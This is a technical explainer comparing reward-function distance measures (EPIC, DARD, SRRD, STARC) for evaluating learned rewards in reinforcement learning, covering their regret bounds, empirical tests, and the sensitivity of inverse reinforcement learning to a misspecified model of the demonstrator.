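Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V(s) by Φ(s). The changes cancel, so c stays the same. Averaging over next states removes redistribution as well. With ‖·‖ for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the summed squares), one STARC distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

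If a reward's standard form is zero everywhere, that form stays at zero instead of being divided by its length. The factor of ½ makes the distance run from 0 to 1.

The table works through the two-path problem with the uniformly random policy.

| | True reward | Shaped candidate | Reversed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| V(B) | 2 | −2 | 1.45 |
| V(C) | 1 | 1 | 1.55 |
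| Standard form, A to B | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Standard form, A to C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.025 |
| Standard form, both exits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled, A to B | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Rescaled, A to C | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from the true reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reversed candidate is at distance 1 from the truth, the maximum. Its preference for C is ten times weaker than the true preference for B, but rescaling removes the difference in strength. In general, the standard form before rescaling is D/2 for the move to B and −D/2 for the move to C, where D is again the return through B minus the return through C. Rescaling keeps only the sign of D, so every reward in this problem is at distance 0, 0.5 or 1 from the truth, and the flat reward is at 0.5. Unlike the earlier losses, this distance jumps exactly where regret does.

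### Three formulas that need no value function

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) is older than STARC. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced it as a way to evaluate learned rewards without training a policy on them. Its standard form is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and U is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping raises the potential of s, the reward R(s, a, s′) falls, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. The first term in the brackets does the same job for s′, and the last one removes a constant.

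EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this completes the second and third steps at once.

The formula contains no transition probabilities, so EPIC can be computed without knowing the dynamics. But it does require a reward for every combination of two states and an action, including impossible ones. The two-path problem has four states, counting the end, and so 16 ordered pairs, but the earlier tables give rewards only for the four moves. If we set the other rewards to 0 and draw states and transitions uniformly, the shaped candidate is at an EPIC distance of 0.86 from the truth and the reversed one at 0.19, so the reversed candidate wrongly appears closer. If the shaped candidate follows the shaping formula on the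 impossible jumps too, its distance is 0. A learned reward is unlikely to do so, because it was never trained on those jumps.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, make this their main objection. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room: a learned reward can give that transition any value at all. Their own distance, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), draws next states from a model of the dynamics:

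R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, S″) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S′, U, S″)],

where S′ follows s and S″ follows s′. In the two-path problem this gives the same standard form as the value-based method, so the distances are again 0 and 1. Impossible transitions can still enter through the last term, because S″ is a successor of s′ and may not be reachable from S′. Wulfe and colleagues accept this on the grounds that the states involved are at least close together.

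Even possible transitions may be missing from a small log. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, where an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's usual estimate divides the sum of the rewards in the sample by the number there would be if no transitions were missing, so gaps distort the averages. In an eight-state test, they shaped the same constant reward in 1,000 random ways and standardised the reward of one transition each time. The results should all have been equal, but their standard deviation rose from 0 with every transition in the sample to 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with about three quarters missing.

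Their method, SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance), uses only states that follow one another in the sample for most of its terms:

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, S₁) − R(s, U, S₂) − γR(S₃, U, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, U, S₅) − γR(S₂, U, S₆) + γR(S₃, U, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, U, S₅)].

- S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s, leaving out end states from S₂.
- S₃ contains every state where a sampled transition starts, and S₄ the states that follow those.
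- S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂.

The first line of averages resembles EPIC's but leaves the potentials of S₁ to S₄ uncancelled, because the four groups can now differ. The remaining four terms cancel those potentials, but the last two of them can still require transitions that don't exist. In the two-path problem, for instance, S₃ includes A and S₆ can be the end, so the formula includes a transition from A straight to the end.

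Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the error that leftover shaping causes, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The comparison assumes that transitions to ordinary successor states are almost never missing, which favours SRRD most. It also divides each error by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others, so SRRD's bound is smaller partly because of how the error is defined.

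### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound for EPIC. Let π̂ be the best policy under R̂. Then

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · d_EPIC(R, R̂)/(1 − γ),

where K is the largest factor by which the best policies under R and R̂ favour any transition at any time step, compared with the coverage distribution. The bound holds in any environment with a finite K, even one that the learner never saw. For the reversed candidate in the example above, K is 16 and the bound exceeds 50, against an actual regret of 0.5.

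Their bound covers only optimal policies, but an agent rarely reaches the exact optimum. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider any change from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that has at least as high a value under the candidate reward R̂. The worst-case regret is the largest drop in true value, J(π₁) − J(π₂), that any such change can cause.

Adding a third path, through a state X, shows the difference. The true returns through B, C and X are 1, 0.5 and 0.

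| Candidate's returns through B, C and X | STARC distance | Regret of its best policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | up to 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right path is optimal under the candidate in the top row, so training an agent to the optimum would not reveal any error. But the candidate assigns the same value, 0.9, to going through C every time and to going through B 90% of the time and X otherwise. The true values are 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, so an agent that switched from the mixture to C would lose 0.4 in true reward.

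Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC metric d there are positive constants L and U, which depend on the environment but not on the rewards, such that

L · range · d(R, R̂) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · range · d(R, R̂),

where range is the true value of the best policy minus that of the worst. In the table, where the range is 1, the worst-case regret is between one and two times the distance. A small distance is thus sufficient for low regret and also necessary for it. It follows that any two pseudometrics with bounds of this form differ by at most a constant factor. If d₁ were tiny for a pair of rewards and d₂ large, the upper bound for d₁ would contradict the lower bound for d₂.

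EPIC has neither bound in this form. The upper bound fails, for example, when the true reward of the two-path problem and its exact negative are both given a reward of 100 for an impossible jump from the end back to A. The two rewards still imply opposite preferences, but the shared 100 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance between them is about 0.02. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it includes a factor of ‖R‖, which the 100 has made large, but it is no longer informative about how much of the available return could be lost.

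EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. For example, two rewards might be nonzero only when the agent leaves B. The first is 2 if the agent ends up in one place and 1 if it ends up in another, and the second is the reverse. In any fixed environment, both rank policies by how often they leave B, yet the EPIC distance between them is above zero. Gleave and colleagues accept this, and argue that no distance can give a lower bound across all environments, because if every action led to a random state, all policies would be worth the same and regret would be zero whatever the rewards. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a separate distance for each environment. In an environment with such random transitions, the distance between any two rewards is zero.

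The value-based STARC distance can still mislead someone who expects the constants L and U to be close to 1, because the theorem proves only that they exist.

### Why the bounds hold

The proof again uses the solid, flat-faced shape formed by the occupancy measures of all policies. With three paths, this shape is a triangle. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes one path, and the other points correspond to mixtures of these policies.

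Each reward gives a direction across this shape, and policies further in that direction have higher value. Shaping and redistribution change only the part of the reward perpendicular to the space containing the shape. That part adds the same amount to every policy's value, so standardising can remove it without changing which policies are better. Every STARC distance between two rewards is then within constant factors of the angle between their remaining directions.

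For the upper bound, suppose two standardised, rescaled rewards are close. Every policy then has nearly the same value under both, so the bracket argument for step-by-step errors limits how much value a switch of policy can lose. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this loss by the length of the standard form, which is at most a constant times the range, since a standardised reward with no range must be zero. This last step fails for EPIC, whose standard form keeps redistributed reward and can be long while the range is tiny.

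The lower bound uses a small ball that fits inside the shape. Among the ball's diameters along which R̂ is constant, we take the one along which R changes most. R̂ gives the policies at its two ends the same value, but their true values differ by the length of R's direction times the diameter times the sine of the angle. In the triangle, the line through corner C on which the top candidate is constant meets the opposite side at 90% B and 10% X. C and this mixture are the two policies that gave the loss of 0.4.

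### Should the distance depend on the dynamics?

| Distance | What it needs besides the rewards | Differences it ignores | Proved bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards for all transitions, even impossible ones | Shaping, scale | Upper |
| DARD | A transition model | Shaping, scale | None |
| SRRD | Sampled transitions | Shaping, scale | Upper |
| STARC, value-based | Sampled transitions and a value function | Shaping, scale, redistribution | Upper and lower |

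Gleave and colleagues want a distance that ignores the dynamics because a reward may be used in environments other than the one it came from. They compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. When moves always succeed, both rewards have the same best route, so a trained agent would behave identically under either. When the agent sometimes slips, a detour is worthwhile under one reward but not the other. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, and computing it doesn't require specifying how slippery the grid is.

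Wulfe and colleagues answer that in many physical settings the dynamics will hardly change between learning and use, while a learned reward's values on impossible transitions are already unreliable. Skalse and colleagues add that a tester who cares about a new environment can compute the distance there. The value-based form needs only samples of what happens after each action, which any agent that can practise already has. Skalse and colleagues also find DARD an awkward compromise, because its standard form may not be a shaped version of the original reward, applying it twice can give a different result from applying it once, and impossible transitions can still affect the result.

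Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation STARC needs. Computing V means either repeatedly updating a policy's estimated values until they settle or training a neural network to predict them. This can take about as much computation as the policy training that these distances were meant to avoid, although evaluating a fixed policy is an easier problem than finding the best one.

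In the two-path problem, AIRL learned a reward that attaches the value of B to the turn at A. Its STARC distance from the true reward is 0 in the original environment but 1 if the turns are swapped, because the distance depends on the environment's dynamics. A tester who knows where the agent will run should use that environment's dynamics, while one who doesn't needs a distance that covers many environments and should expect looser bounds.

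### How well the distances predict regret

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated ball that must roll around a wall to reach a goal. They wrote the true reward themselves and trained several learners on data generated from it. They then trained new agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A return near −5 is good.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, expert coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
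|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to step labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards with small distances also had good returns, even in the new maze. The policies AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze (returns of −5.4 and −5.1), so judging AIRL by those policies would have missed the faults in its rewards.

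Gleave and colleagues designed the mirage reward to make the test misleading. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert runs rarely go there, so the distance measured on either is tiny, even though an agent trained on the mirage fails. A mixture of the two reaches the spot often enough for the distance to show the difference. Coverage therefore matters when testing a reward, just as it does when learning one.

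One baseline for EPIC correlates the returns of whole episodes. This works if all episodes start in the same state. With two or more starting states, shaping the rewards can make the correlation close to 1 or −1, whatever the original rewards were. Another baseline searches for the closest pair of rewards equivalent to the two being compared. It took 31 hours on one problem, while EPIC took less than two hours, or 17 seconds when run at lower precision.

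Skalse and colleagues ran a larger comparison on random problems with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. They built 223 distances from different standard forms, scalings and final measures, computed each one for 49,152 pairs of rewards, and correlated it with the regret of optimal policies.

| Standard form | Correlation with regret, ordinary length | Best choice of lengths | Ordinary length, no rescaling |
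|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| EPIC | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| DARD | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Value-based, without averaging over next states | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Value-based (STARC) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

Rescaling matters most, and without it standardising did more harm than good. With ordinary lengths, the STARC form did best and was the least sensitive to the choice of length. Its correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 when the rewards were rescaled, while EPIC's fell as low as 0.05. When the lengths weight each transition by its probability, DARD and the simpler value-based form do about as well as STARC. Skalse and colleagues suggest that such weights remove some of the redistribution themselves, because they give impossible transitions no influence. The random rewards took an independent value for each next state, possible or not. Real rewards seldom vary so much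 with the next state, so the gap between EPIC and STARC may be smaller on real tasks.

Large environments need sampling, which makes the distances harder to interpret. Without the factor of ½, the STARC distance runs from 0 to 2. On a simulated robot arm, the estimates of this distance were 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, but the shaped copy should have scored 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. A tester could use such estimates to rank rewards but not to certify that one is correct.

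Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC in a navigation task with several agents and a robot-arm task. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether a distance recognises two samples of equivalent rewards, not whether it predicts regret. On these equivalent rewards, SRRD approached zero with far fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When agents could move only between neighbouring squares, EPIC was barely better than not standardising. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. They did not include STARC in the comparison.

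A tester without the true reward can still use these distances in two ways. If a carefully built proxy is within ε of the true reward, then by the triangle inequality, any learned reward's distance to the proxy differs from its distance to the true reward by at most ε. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping the rewards that different methods learn and trusting the largest group. This helps only if the methods make different mistakes, and methods that share a wrong model of the demonstrator may agree on the same wrong reward.

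### Training on a distance

A distance that predicts regret is an attractive training loss when there is a target reward to train towards. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) describes itself as the first known work to use EPIC in an optimisation objective. It omits the last term of EPIC's formula, which is a constant and so doesn't affect the correlation. A robotics method from 2025 trains a reward model by minimising the EPIC distance between the model and labels on segments of demonstrations. These labels have no natural scale, so a loss that ignores scale suits them better than squared error, which would train the model to match their arbitrary magnitudes.

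These distances work as losses only if the target is informative wherever the learner evaluates it. If annotators labelled only the first moves of the two-path problem, the target would be 0 for both paths, and its correlation with anything would be undefined. Rescaling also makes the loss unstable near a flat reward, where a tiny change can reverse the direction of the rescaled reward. In the two-path problem, the STARC distance is 1 for every negative D and 0 for every positive D. This makes it good for evaluating a reward but bad for training one, because its slope is zero on both sides and gradient descent cannot reduce it. With three or more paths, the distance changes gradually, as the earlier table shows.

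### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

Distances can also measure how far a wrong assumption about the demonstrator can move the learned reward from the true one. An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate determined only whether the two rewards were equivalent, and Hong and colleagues (2022) used the Euclidean distance, which shaping and scaling can distort. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a STARC distance with the same factor of ½, and defines a model of the demonstrator as ε-robust to an error if the learned reward is always within ε of the true reward despite that error.

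The paper proves that if a model ignores shaping, it is not ε-robust to a wrong discount for any ε below 0.5, however small the error. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between standardised rewards. The optimality, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models all ignore shaping.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-path problem uses a discount of 0.51 and the learner assumes 0.5. The learner then treats the true reward as interchangeable with one that gives 50 for moving to B and −98 for leaving it, because 50 − 0.5 × 98 = 1, the same return as under the true reward. At the demonstrator's discount, the path through B returns 50 − 0.51 × 98 = 0.02 and the path through C returns 0.51. The learner may end up with a reward that makes C the better path, at the maximum distance from the true reward.

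A similar result holds for wrong transition probabilities, with redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose that leaving B leads to one of two end states, and the learner assigns each a probability of 50%. It can't distinguish a reward function that gives 2 for both states from one that gives −98 for the first and 102 for the second. If the true probability of the first state is 51%, the second reward function gives 0 on average, and C again looks better.

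By contrast, a wrong β in the Boltzmann model, or a wrong weight on entropy, changes only the scale of the learned reward, which the distance ignores.

A more general theorem covers small errors in the observed policy, which any finite log produces. For any continuous model of the demonstrator, such as the Boltzmann model, and any threshold, however small, there are two rewards almost at the maximum distance whose policies differ by less than the threshold. In the two-path problem, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 goes through B 50.25% of the time if D is 0.01 and 49.75% if it is −0.01. These two rewards are at distance 1, but a learner would need well over 100,000 runs to tell them apart reliably. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because shaping can make up the difference in size without affecting D.

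These are worst cases, and each depends on an extreme reward. The discount example requires a potential about 50 times larger than any true reward, and the last one requires a demonstrator who hardly cares which path she takes. If the learner knew that no reward exceeds 3 in size, a discount error of 0.01 could shift D by at most 0.06. The paper notes that restricting the candidate rewards may rule out the bad pairs, as long as the true reward stays in the set. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the learned reward, and better models reduced them.
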